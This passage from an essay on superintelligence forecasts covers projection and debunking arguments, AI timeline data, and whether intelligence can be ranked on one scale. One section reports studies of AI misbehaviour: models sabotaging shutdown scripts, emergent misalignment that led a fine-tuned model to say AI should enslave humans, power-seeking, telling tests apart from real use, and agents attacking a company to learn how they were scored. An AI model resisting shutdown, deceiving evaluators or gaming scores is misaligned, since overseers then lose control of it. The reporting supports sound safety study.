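He also proposes a modified problem, in which engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than anywhere else, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do, in the original argument as well.

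I find Thorstad's last objection the most convincing. He can help an old lady across the street, or he can rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the values he puts on these four acts, most arrangements would make him a criminal. But he didn't get his values by shuffling, so it isn't luck that he helps her. Developers don't shuffle a machine's values either, but train it, however imperfectly, to have good ones.

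The weakness is how much this relies on training. Thorstad told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This was an informal check, and a model that gives the right answer in conversation may still act differently when it has a task to finish. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports a 2023 finding that language models trained to maximise their score in games took the most power-seeking actions. It adds that punishing such behaviour might only teach a model to seek power where nobody is watching.

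### Motives learned from human writing

The evolutionary argument also has a gap that was hard to see before language models became common. These systems never went through natural selection, but they learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, nearly all of it written by humans, who did. Bostrom noted in 2012 that a machine made by copying a human brain might inherit the person's motives. A language model is a much looser copy of many people, and it could pick up some of their motives in a similar way.

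Imran, Lulla and Sappington (2025), in *The Subject of Emergent Misalignment in Superintelligence*, suggest that models absorb unresolved human conflicts over power, freedom and domination. Their essay is speculative, relies heavily on psychoanalysis and reports no experiment, but another study gives the idea some support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

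The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause. The model seems to have learned what kind of character would secretly write such code, and then played that character elsewhere. Researchers at OpenAI later found supporting evidence inside the model. A pattern of activity that controlled the effect responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters.

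If this is right, a model may learn the alpha-male motives Pinker described from the villains in our books. Anyone who saw a human villain in the hostile model would not be projecting, because the trait would really be there. The training text presumably includes stories about hostile AI too, so the forecasters' fears could help to produce the behaviour they describe. The same text also contains much kindness and good sense, which must partly explain the decency Thorstad found in GPT-4o. The hostile model was also an artificial case, because the researchers had given it unusual training. Most of its answers were harmless, and the OpenAI team could restore its good behaviour with a few hundred ordinary examples.

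### Why a model might resist a shutdown

In 2019, Pinker could say that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab. Researchers can now study his older question of why a machine would want to disable its safeguards. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. They could edit the program that carried out the shutdown. Several leading models of the time sometimes sabotaged it, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. In some versions of the test, a model sabotaged the program in up to 97 per cent of runs.

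This resistance may come only from trying to finish the problems, though it looks like a survival instinct. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test and thought the instructions were ambiguous, since the model had been told both to complete the task and to permit the shutdown. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority, they no longer saw any resistance. That fits Russell's coffee machine better than a fear of death. But Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance depended on how strongly the wording suggested self-preservation, as we might expect if the models were partly imitating people.

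Models' behaviour in tests is an uncertain guide to their behaviour in real use. Imran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fan and others in which leading models could consistently distinguish the two. The machines' apparent aims can also be less familiar than survival or conquest. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked the company Hugging Face in July mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored.

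## Whether the origin of a forecast counts against it

Most of these charges explain a forecast by something about the people who make it, such as a dead father, a high IQ or a career in Silicon Valley. Logic textbooks warn against concluding from such an explanation that the forecast is wrong. They call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by its origin. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) writes that a belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is there, whether the person formed the belief by looking at the mat or because of a blow to the head.

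But we are often right to judge beliefs by their origins. Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't check all the positions it considered before a move, so we trust the move because we know how the program searches. Yudkowsky told Horgan that psychoanalysing people never works as a way to forecast facts, but he accepts the critics' principle that how a belief came about can affect how far we should trust it.

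### When a debunking argument works

A debunking argument is meant to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives such arguments two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds the belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it produces beliefs regardless of whether they are true. A coin flip is off track, and so is the affection of a mother who would admire her son whatever he did.

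The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some irrelevant causes. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. *The Archimedean Urge* points out that we believe everything we do because of accidents, such as where we were born and how we were educated. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track cause leave no room for good reasons. He discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the disease gave Marx the idea, he may have kept it because he then found good reasons for it. Kurzweil's grief may likewise have drawn him to intelligent machines, but a critic has to show that it also explains his conclusions about them, for instance because it made him accept evidence he would otherwise have rejected.

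*Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) uses the example of Freud, who traced belief in God to the guilt of sons who had killed their father in the distant past. If this were true, it would undermine the belief, because repressed guilt is not a reliable guide to whether God exists. But few scientists take the story seriously. The charge that the singularity is a projection often has the same weakness. The epistemic premise is easy to defend, since fear of death is a poor guide to the future of computing. The causal premise, that this fear produces the forecast, needs evidence, and critics such as Thelot offer little besides a resemblance between two stories.

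Even a successful debunking argument shows only that someone holds a belief for a bad reason, not that the belief is false. Kahane distinguishes whether someone's belief *is* justified from whether it *could* be. If Kurzweil turned out to believe in the singularity for a bad reason, anyone could still examine Good's inference.

Kahane adds that people sometimes run out of reasons for a belief and are left with intuition alone. Debunking the intuition then leaves the belief unsupported. Parts of the case for an intelligence explosion rest on little more than intuition. Chalmers has little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis, and Good guessed that a machine Newton would cost only slightly more than a machine baby. If a critic could show that people find these steps plausible only because they prize intelligence, defenders would need other support for them.

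Klement says the origin of a belief could show that it is false if the process behind it were "anti-reliable", producing false beliefs much more often than true ones. He sees little reason to think that wishful thinking is anti-reliable, and compares it to a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right about half the time. That rate doesn't hold for every question, though. If the ball answers that your house will burn down this year, the chance that it's right is far below half. Because the answer is random, it gives you no reason to change what you thought before you asked.

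### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose we give a forecast a 10 per cent chance of being true, and experts have an 80 per cent chance of endorsing it if it is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Of a thousand such forecasts, 100 are true, and the experts endorse 80 of them. The other 900 are false, and the experts endorse 180 of those. So 80 of the 260 endorsed forecasts are true, and an endorsement raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent.

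Now suppose the experts want the forecast to be true so much that they would endorse it with probability 0.7 even if it were false. They still endorse 80 true forecasts, but they also endorse 630 false ones, so only about 11 per cent of the forecasts they endorse are true. The bias has removed nearly all the value of the endorsement, but the probability is no lower than before the experts spoke. It would be lower only if they endorsed false forecasts more readily than true ones, which is Klement's anti-reliability.

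The same method covers other cases. The figures are all invented, and only the comparison between them matters.

| Who endorses the forecast | Chance of endorsing it if true | Chance of endorsing it if false | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased experts | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Experts with an even chance of being biased | 80% | 45% | 16% |
| Experts who want it to be true | 80% | 70% | 11% |
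| People who would endorse it either way | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Experts who want it to be false | 50% | 5% | 53% |

A critic who only suspects that the experts are biased can't discount them as much as one who has shown that they are. People who endorse a forecast they wish were false can be more persuasive than people who have no preference.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the experts keeps its value. Suppose a laboratory gets a result that is four times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. That result raises the probability from 11 per cent to about 33, whatever the experts hoped for. In practice the evidence may be less independent, because the people who hope for a result often run the tests and choose which ones to publish.

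The projection charge is therefore a good reply to anyone who argues that so many clever people can't be wrong. Klement points out that this argument works only if the belief's truth is the best explanation of why people hold it, so it is fair to offer another explanation. Kahane quotes Parfit making a similar point about evolution. If evolution would have given us all an attitude whether or not it was justified, our sharing it is no evidence that it is justified, and the question remains open. The same reply applies to lists of famous people who fear or welcome superintelligence, but not to Chalmers's premises, because he doesn't ask anyone to accept them on his authority.

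It is hard in practice to judge an argument without thinking about who made it. When the forecaster isn't an expert, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) suggest in *How We're Predicting AI* that we check ourselves by asking whether we would find the prediction more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber.

### Turning the charge round

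Kahane notes that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking. In the 1950 paper that proposed his test for machine intelligence, Alan Turing suspected that many sceptics rejected the idea of a thinking machine because they liked to believe that humans were superior to the rest of creation. He expected this feeling to be especially strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more highly than other people do.

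Cegłowski also starts from clever people's high opinion of intelligence, but he concludes that it leads them to believe in superintelligence rather than doubt it. Both explanations are plausible. But if pride in one's intelligence can produce either belief or disbelief, finding it in a forecaster doesn't tell us which way it has biased the forecast.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) claims that speculation about superintelligence serves "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality", and questions the psychological maturity of people in computer science. Grba is an artist, and someone could reply that artists have a motive to believe machines will never be truly creative, but that argument would be no better. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander jokes that Chiang naturally mistakes fears about AI for science fiction because he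 writes science fiction.

Financial interests are easier to document than unconscious wishes, but they too can bias statements in different directions. A company that is raising money benefits if investors think its machines will soon be able to do almost anything. It may also benefit if they think the machines could be dangerous, since that implies the machines are powerful. When the same company talks to a regulator or a nervous customer, it has a reason to be reassuring. We therefore need to know the audience before we can say how the company's interests would bias a statement. Telling every audience the same thing would be some evidence of sincerity.

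### Do forecasters expect to be saved just in time?

One form of wishful thinking, if it exists, should be visible in the dates that forecasters give. Kevin Kelly, the critic of "thinkism", described it in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to live for ever by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993 she collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared them with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case.

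The journalist Joel Garreau had a similar suspicion about other technologies, so Kelly named a law after Maes and Garreau. The Maes-Garreau law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. People often use the name for a stronger claim, that forecasters place the event just before they would otherwise die.

The original evidence is weak. Maes didn't keep her data. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity himself and found that half of them placed it within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. Half is not a majority, and the assumption is generous because it lets a forty-year-old choose any date in the next sixty years and still satisfy the law. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, so the singularity he predicts falls within his lifetime by Kelly's standard but 27 years too late by the standard Maes used.

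Kelly also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve a wish to be saved, which is that we find it hard to imagine the world after our own death and so place the events we can imagine before it. He remarks that forecasters expected many things, including China overtaking the American economy and the world's population peaking, to happen around 2040, when most people born in 1950 would be dead. Neither of these events would save anyone from dying, so if the dates do cluster there, fear of death is unlikely to be the only reason.

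Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger claim on a larger set of predictions. For the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. For 55 predictions, he and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die, and they compared that year with the predicted one. The two were within five years of each other in only 12 cases (22 per cent). An earlier test of 37 predictions, which Armstrong described in *AI timeline predictions*, had found six such cases (16 per cent).

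If the predicted dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around each forecaster's expected death, about nine of the 55 would fall within five years of it by chance. Twelve did, which is not much more, so the test gives almost no support to the idea that forecasters aim for the end of their lives. But it doesn't rule out a milder wish just to see the singularity, since someone with that wish should be just as pleased if it comes twenty years before he dies.

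AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test on a later version of the data. If forecasters chose dates near their own expected deaths, a seventy-year-old would predict a much shorter wait for AI than a thirty-year-old. The correlation between age and predicted wait was -0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts takes this as evidence that wishful thinking doesn't strongly influence the dates. It also points out that human-level AI would not in itself save anyone's life. The law might still hold for predictions of mind uploading, the subject of Maes's lost data, or of the singularity, since a person afraid of death would care most about these events.

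The Singularity Institute paid for the database, and Sotala worked there. The institute's staff had an obvious reason to want believers cleared of wishful thinking. But Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that dates for human-level AI were generally unreliable, which was unflattering to the institute. They also published the data so that other people could check it for mistakes, and those who checked found one.

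### Who expects it soonest

Armstrong and Sotala reported that the predictions of 62 experts looked much like those of 33 non-experts. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, Good, Kurzweil and Brooks appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

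Their finding about the length of the wait doesn't depend on that column. In 34 of the 95 predictions, human-level AI was between 16 and 25 years away. Good's 1962 guess of 1978 was 16 years ahead, and the midpoint of Vinge's range was 24 years ahead in 1993. One explanation is that forecasters are motivated by reputation rather than a wish for immortality, since someone who chooses such a date can claim to be working on something important and will probably have retired before anyone can prove him wrong.

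Forecasts that keep putting AI about 20 years away could also be an honest mistake, or not a mistake at all. If AI had a constant 3.4 per cent chance of arriving each year, the best estimate would always be about 20 years, just as the expected wait for a radioactive atom to decay never gets shorter. But a constant chance would be an odd model for a field in which people are learning things. Kurzweil is an exception to the pattern, because since 1999 he has kept to his date of 2029 for a machine that can pass the Turing test, which has gone from thirty years away to about three.

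When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, large differences appeared. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these median dates for human-level AI, from predictions made after 2000:

| Group | Median date |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

Researchers who are trying to build a general intelligence have the most to gain from the belief that it is near, and they expect it 18 years sooner than their colleagues in the rest of AI. This could be because their hopes influence their forecasts, because they know more about the subject, or because people who already think it is near are more likely to choose this work. Kahane gives a comparable example from philosophy, where nearly everyone rejects the idea that pleasure is the only good, but undergraduates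 who accept it may be less likely to go on to graduate school.

The medians don't show which explanation is right, but they do count against a purely commercial one. Futurists gave the earliest dates of all, and they don't usually have an AI laboratory to finance, though they do have books and talks to sell. If human-level AI arrives in about 2033, the researchers with the strongest motive for optimism will have made one of the best forecasts.

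Any collection of public predictions also has a selection problem because, as a reader commented under Armstrong's post, people are more likely to think the subject worth discussing if they expect AI soon. Surveys partly avoid this by asking people who hadn't volunteered an opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a survey of researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals, found a median of 2047 for machines that could do every task better than people, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the wording made a difference of 69 years, nearly four times the gap between the two groups of AI researchers. This instability is enough to explain why the opinions are unreliable, without a theory about wishes.

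Armstrong and Sotala give a simpler reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts develop good judgement when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets such feedback. Two years later, Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, including criticisms of AI by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle and predictions by Kurzweil. The three found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

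Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports that AI experts are also far more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Hope could explain this difference, but so could knowledge, or the fact that people who dislike AI don't often make a career of it. AI Impacts proposed a better test, which is to check whether the individuals who expect AI to be good also expect it soon.

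Critics can cite the record of failed predictions without discussing motives. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. The list is a fair warning against confident prophecies, although it could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. Its relevance to AI also depends on whether AI forecasts belong on it. Armstrong's readers disagreed about this. One suggested comparing AI forecasts with predictions of the Second Coming and similar religious predictions, and also with predictions of the flying car. Another replied that space travel, energy and neuroscience were equally natural comparisons, and that people tend to choose the comparison that gives the answer they already expect.

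### Are the warnings a form of advertising?

More recent evidence weakens the claim that experts exaggerate progress because they hope for it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If hope or salesmanship dominated these forecasts, we would expect them to be too high. But the finding is about the median expert, and a few of the most optimistic could still be predicting what they wish for. It also concerns benchmarks, and an expert can underestimate next year's scores and still be wrong to expect an intelligence explosion. Researchers may also have motives for underestimating progress, since someone who remembers earlier failures might prefer predicting an advance too late to looking foolish.

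In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, whose title presumably refers to developing the most advanced AI more slowly. Many of them probably own shares in their companies, which could lose value if development slowed. If so, they would be like the reluctant experts in the last row of the table, whose endorsement counts for more because it goes against their interests.

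Critics such as O'Sullivan, who regard the companies' alarm as promotion, will not be impressed. Grba extends the charge to researchers outside the companies, arguing that institutes that study the dangers of AI help the industry spread speculation about it. He notes that the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) became prominent with financial backing from the technology sector. He also claims that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would come about. This is unfair, since *Superintelligence* has a chapter on the possible ways, but unlike the point about funding, it addresses Bostrom's argument, and a reader can check it.

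The promotional explanation fits a chief executive better than an engineer who signs a statement. An ordinary employee gains little from making the company look powerful, and may annoy the management. But signing requires little sacrifice unless something happens as a result, and a slowdown that applied to every company could protect the ones already in the lead. People who think AI will be extremely powerful are also more likely to join these companies, so a large number of them agreeing is less surprising than it would be in an unrelated profession. And we can't tell from the number of signatures alone what share of the workforce agreed, or what those who didn't sign believe.

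How companies act when a warning conflicts with their profits would be more informative. A company that delayed a profitable product because of its own warnings would be hard to accuse of mere promotion, since advertising ought to stop when it begins to reduce sales. The delay would show that the company believed the warnings, though it could still be mistaken about the danger.

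## Whether intelligence is one quantity with room above the human level

A forecaster can be sincere about an intelligence explosion and still be wrong, because intelligence may not be able to grow in the way the forecast requires. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether all minds can be ranked on one scale, whether that scale has a top, and whether any such top is near the human level. An explosion could still happen if the scale has a top, as long as there is room for machines to go far beyond people. It may not require a single scale either, since Chalmers's argument also works for one ability, such as programming, if other important abilities rise with it.

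### The ladder of minds

The linear model of intelligence is the assumption that we can rank all minds from less to more intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain that forecasts of explosive growth depend on this assumption, because a growth curve plots intelligence against time, which is impossible if minds can't be ranked.

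The best-known attack on the idea that intelligence is one quantity comes from Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, who links it to an outdated view of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Bacteria and cockroaches are as highly evolved as we are, because they too have three billion years of successful reproduction behind them. Kelly says that nobody has a measurement that could rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and that machines will think differently from us rather than better.

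The squirrel example shows that some minds are hard to compare, but others can still be ranked. A machine that does everything another does, and does all of it better, ranks higher however we weigh the different abilities. A superintelligence would come close to outdoing humans in this way, so the term is meaningful, and the main question is whether anyone could build one.

Kelly thinks no machine can be good at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, but none of them very well. After two hundred years of industry, he points out, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. But trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed. The knife is worse than a box of separate tools because it has to fit in a pocket, whereas a data centre can store a different program for every job and switch between them. Trade-offs make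 it expensive to build a machine that is good at everything, which is a weaker conclusion than Kelly's.

### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

In his 2017 essay, Chollet argues against the idea of general intelligence. His most technical argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of solving problems does better than chance across *all* possible problems. If so, a mind can only be good at particular kinds of problem, and he says the human mind specialises in the problem of being human.

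Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI explains with coin tosses why the theorem matters so little. Suppose that every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely. Then even after a thousand heads in a row, the next toss is as likely to be tails as heads, and nobody can do better than guess. The theorem is about worlds like that, and we don't live in one. In a world with patterns, some predictors are more general than others:

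- The simplest always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. It is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others.

- Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails make it about 67 per cent. It handles a coin of any bias, but if the tosses strictly alternate, it goes on giving heads about an even chance.

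- A person notices the alternation.

- Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer can run, considers every pattern that a computer program could produce and favours the simpler ones.

Once it has seen enough tosses, each of these does nearly as well as the one before it on the cases that suit the earlier one, and also succeeds in cases where the earlier one fails. This refutes the argument from the theorem. It doesn't prove that real minds form such a neat series, since a squirrel lacks many of our abilities but has some that we lack.

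Chollet also argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and says that children who grow up without human company never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that the human brain is still far more general than the octopus's, because people have walked on the Moon, where neither species evolved to live. He adds that children grew up among people as humans evolved, so natural selection did not favor a brain that could develop without them, but engineers might design one that could.

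He adds that even if a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, it may not need much, and that an AI might master an octopus's body in three days. The reasoning is fair, but current AI systems need a great deal of experience. A leading language model learns from more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. It processes that text in months, however, so the requirement has slowed progress less than Chollet's argument would suggest.

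Chollet's last main argument is that self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation rather than the individual brain. No person could build an AI alone, and he expects that no AI could build a better one alone either. Chiang says much the same in a 2021 essay, and de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, mostly agrees with him. Chollet thinks self-improving loops are already common and don't lead to explosive growth. Better factory robots help to make better factory robots, and money can be invested to make more money.

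Yudkowsky replies that some loops are much faster than others, and gives the example of neutrons in a nuclear bomb, whose loop is fast enough to cause an explosion. He then imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but whose computers only partly keep up. He guesses that they would make progress perhaps fifty times faster. There is no evidence for that number, but Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck implies that progress would hardly speed up.

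### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the linear model without going as far as Chollet. They accept that intelligence can be more or less general, and define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. But they deny that we can reduce it to one number without making arbitrary choices. To get the number, we would have to list every kind of task, decide how much each matters and combine the results, and two equally reasonable methods might give the same system very different scores.

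Suppose a machine gets 9 out of 10 for mathematics and 2 for handling objects, and a person gets 5 for each. If the two abilities count equally, the machine has the higher average, 5.5 to 5, but if handling objects counts double, the person does, 5 to about 4.3. Nothing about the machine or the person determines which weights to use. But if engineers improve the machine's handling of objects from 2 to 6, it has the higher average with any weights.

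Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine is unlikely ever to surpass humans across all abilities. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it works so differently from a brain that its strengths and weaknesses won't match ours. They expect people to keep some advantages even over machines that are extremely good at what professors and graduate students do.

Their prediction counts more against the usual definition of superintelligence than against the explosion. A machine could be hopeless at reading facial expressions or threading a needle and still surpass everyone at designing AI, which is all Good's inference requires. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they develop, also warns that a machine could become very powerful without ever resembling a person, so people who expect it to become like us before it surpasses us may miss the signs.

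The same view affects what we can conclude from a machine's mistakes. Researchers can make an image-recognition program misidentify a picture by changing it so slightly that no person would notice. Critics have often used such errors, like taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, as evidence that these systems understand nothing. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People also make absurd mistakes about optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

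Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to successes. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but IQ scores predict a person's other abilities only because those abilities tend to correlate in people, and they may not correlate in a machine. Inferring general intelligence from a model's IQ score is therefore the same mistake as inferring a general lack of it from a silly error.

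### Faster is not the same as more intelligent

Some forecasts of explosive growth are about speed rather than intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) separates the two by imagining intelligent programs that live in a simulated world. If engineers double the speed of the computer, the programs think twice as fast, but everything around them also happens twice as fast. They notice no change unless they can observe the outside world, which then seems to slow down. People watching from outside see the programs speed up until their activity is incomprehensible, but neither they nor the programs have seen anyone become more intelligent.

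Speeding up only the thinker gives it longer to consider each event and should improve its decisions, although there is probably a limit to how much it can work out from the same information. Hutter points out that people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. Toby Walsh similarly objects that a dog that thought a million times faster would still be a dog, which the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls the argument of the fast-thinking dog.

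The review answers that someone might copy a human brain into software. A fast copy of a person would have more than eleven days to think for every second outside, enough to do a lot that people can't do in a second. So how much speed helps depends on what is being sped up. A machine that could already do AI research would gain a great deal from running faster, even if nobody would call it more intelligent.

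### Where the ceiling might be

Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007. An agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its average success across every environment a computer could simulate, weighted toward simpler ones. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines could only approach it.

On this measure, intelligence has a ceiling, but we can't infer from that alone how far below it people are. Hutter compares noughts and crosses with chess. Perfect play in noughts and crosses is easy to learn, and a player who has learned it can't improve. Perfect play also exists in chess, but nobody can calculate it. The best programs are rated hundreds of points above the highest rating any person has reached. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with seven pieces or fewer, and in some of these the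 winner needs more than 500 moves to force mate, following plans that grandmasters can't explain. People can therefore reach the ceiling in noughts and crosses but are well below it in chess. Everyone is at the ceiling when predicting a fair coin, because there is no pattern to find.

Kelly argues that intelligence must be finite because every physical quantity we know of is finite, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But finiteness gives little reason to think the limit is near the human level. Speed has a limit too, and light travels more than twenty million times faster than the best sprinter. Yudkowsky calls this sort of argument "bounded, therefore harmless", and observes that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either. Hutter admits that people may already be close to the best possible at achieving their goals, but he doubts it and sees no good argument that humans should be near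 the top of even the biological scale. Walsh, in questioning the explosion, asks why the human level should be special, which also counts against a ceiling at that level. Yampolskiy notes that Walsh disputes only that runaway growth has to follow, not that AI could surpass us.

We can't use the measure to determine how much room there is above the human level, because the weights it gives to different environments depend on the programming language used to define simplicity. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that a suitably odd choice of language can give almost any agent a score close to the top or the bottom. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about arbitrary weights therefore applies even to this rigorous definition.

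Whether growth in intelligence looks like an explosion can also depend on the units. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence *I* approaches the maximum of 1. If we measure it by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, the values 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. The successive gains now grow instead of shrinking, although the program plays the same moves. Hutter thinks the first scale is more natural, but he suggests that among very advanced agents a tiny advantage might be decisive, as a fraction of a second is in a race.

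Chess ratings are a practical example of how the choice of scale affects whether progress looks linear or exponential. The blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, CITP (2018), objects to Good's word "unquestionably" and discusses chess as an area where ability can be measured. Under the usual rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred. If each doubling of computing power adds the same number of rating points, progress is linear in rating and exponential in the ratio of expected scores, so sceptics and enthusiasts can both describe it correctly.

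Kelly ran into the same difficulty when he asked experts for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. They told him they had no suitable measure. Kurzweil wrote to him that AI improves level by level, and that each level requires exponentially more complexity than the last. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion. But unless we know what a machine can do at each level, we can't tell whether adding one level a decade would be slow progress or a catastrophe.

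*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) describes a different sort of limit. It measures the intelligence of ideal reasoning machines by ordinals, numbers that continue the counting numbers past infinity. Suppose one machine designs another, and knows the new machine's code and that all its mathematical claims are true. The designer can then rely on everything the new machine knows, and also knows that the new machine is reliable, so the designer ranks higher. In a chain of such designs, each machine is therefore less intelligent than the one before, and the chain must end because every descending series of ordinals ends.

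The proof would rule out even a single improvement, so its assumption needs checking. Companies build better language models without a proof that all of a model's mathematical statements are true, and evolution produced minds without any knowledge of them. The paper itself allows that an explosion might be possible if several machines work on a design together.

### Chiang's compiler

Chiang's essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* appeared in the *New Yorker* in March 2021. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang argues that an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more we examine the assumptions behind it.

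The Mac Observer's *The Singularity: Can Computers Make Themselves Smarter?* highlights a comparison between Good's argument and the ontological argument for the existence of God. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive of, and reasoned that God must exist because a being that exists is greater than an imaginary one. Most philosophers think you can't define something into existence. Good likewise made his machine a better designer by definition. The comparison is a fair criticism of Good's paragraph, but not of Chalmers's version, which states the proportionality thesis that Good left out.

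Chiang also applies the idea of self-improvement to people. He argues that if someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350, then clever people today should be able to do something similar at lower levels, where it should be easier. Yet they can't raise a person's IQ from 70 to 100. The blogger cowtrix replies in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* that these steps are too big. A person with an IQ of 300 might produce someone with an IQ of 301, and fifty such steps would make up the difference.

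Smaller steps help only if each one makes the next possible. As with the imagined teaching explosion, the better reply is that engineers can change things in a machine that nobody can change in a person. Chiang doubts that an AI has hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone could turn without understanding how it works. cowtrix answers that computing power is such a knob. The record since 2021 supports this, because companies have made language models much more capable by training them with more computing power, and still don't understand in any detail how the models work. However, these increases in computing power have been expensive, and people have made them rather than the models themselves.

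Chiang also imagines an AI that is as good as an average programmer but a hundred times faster, running for a year. He compares it to an ordinary person locked in a room for a century with one programming task, who might well achieve very little. cowtrix calls this comparison anthropomorphic, since you can give a program more computers but can't give a prisoner a second brain. Critics of the singularity hypothesis usually make this charge themselves, but it has some merit here, because Chiang's example works partly by making us imagine how bored and lonely we would be.

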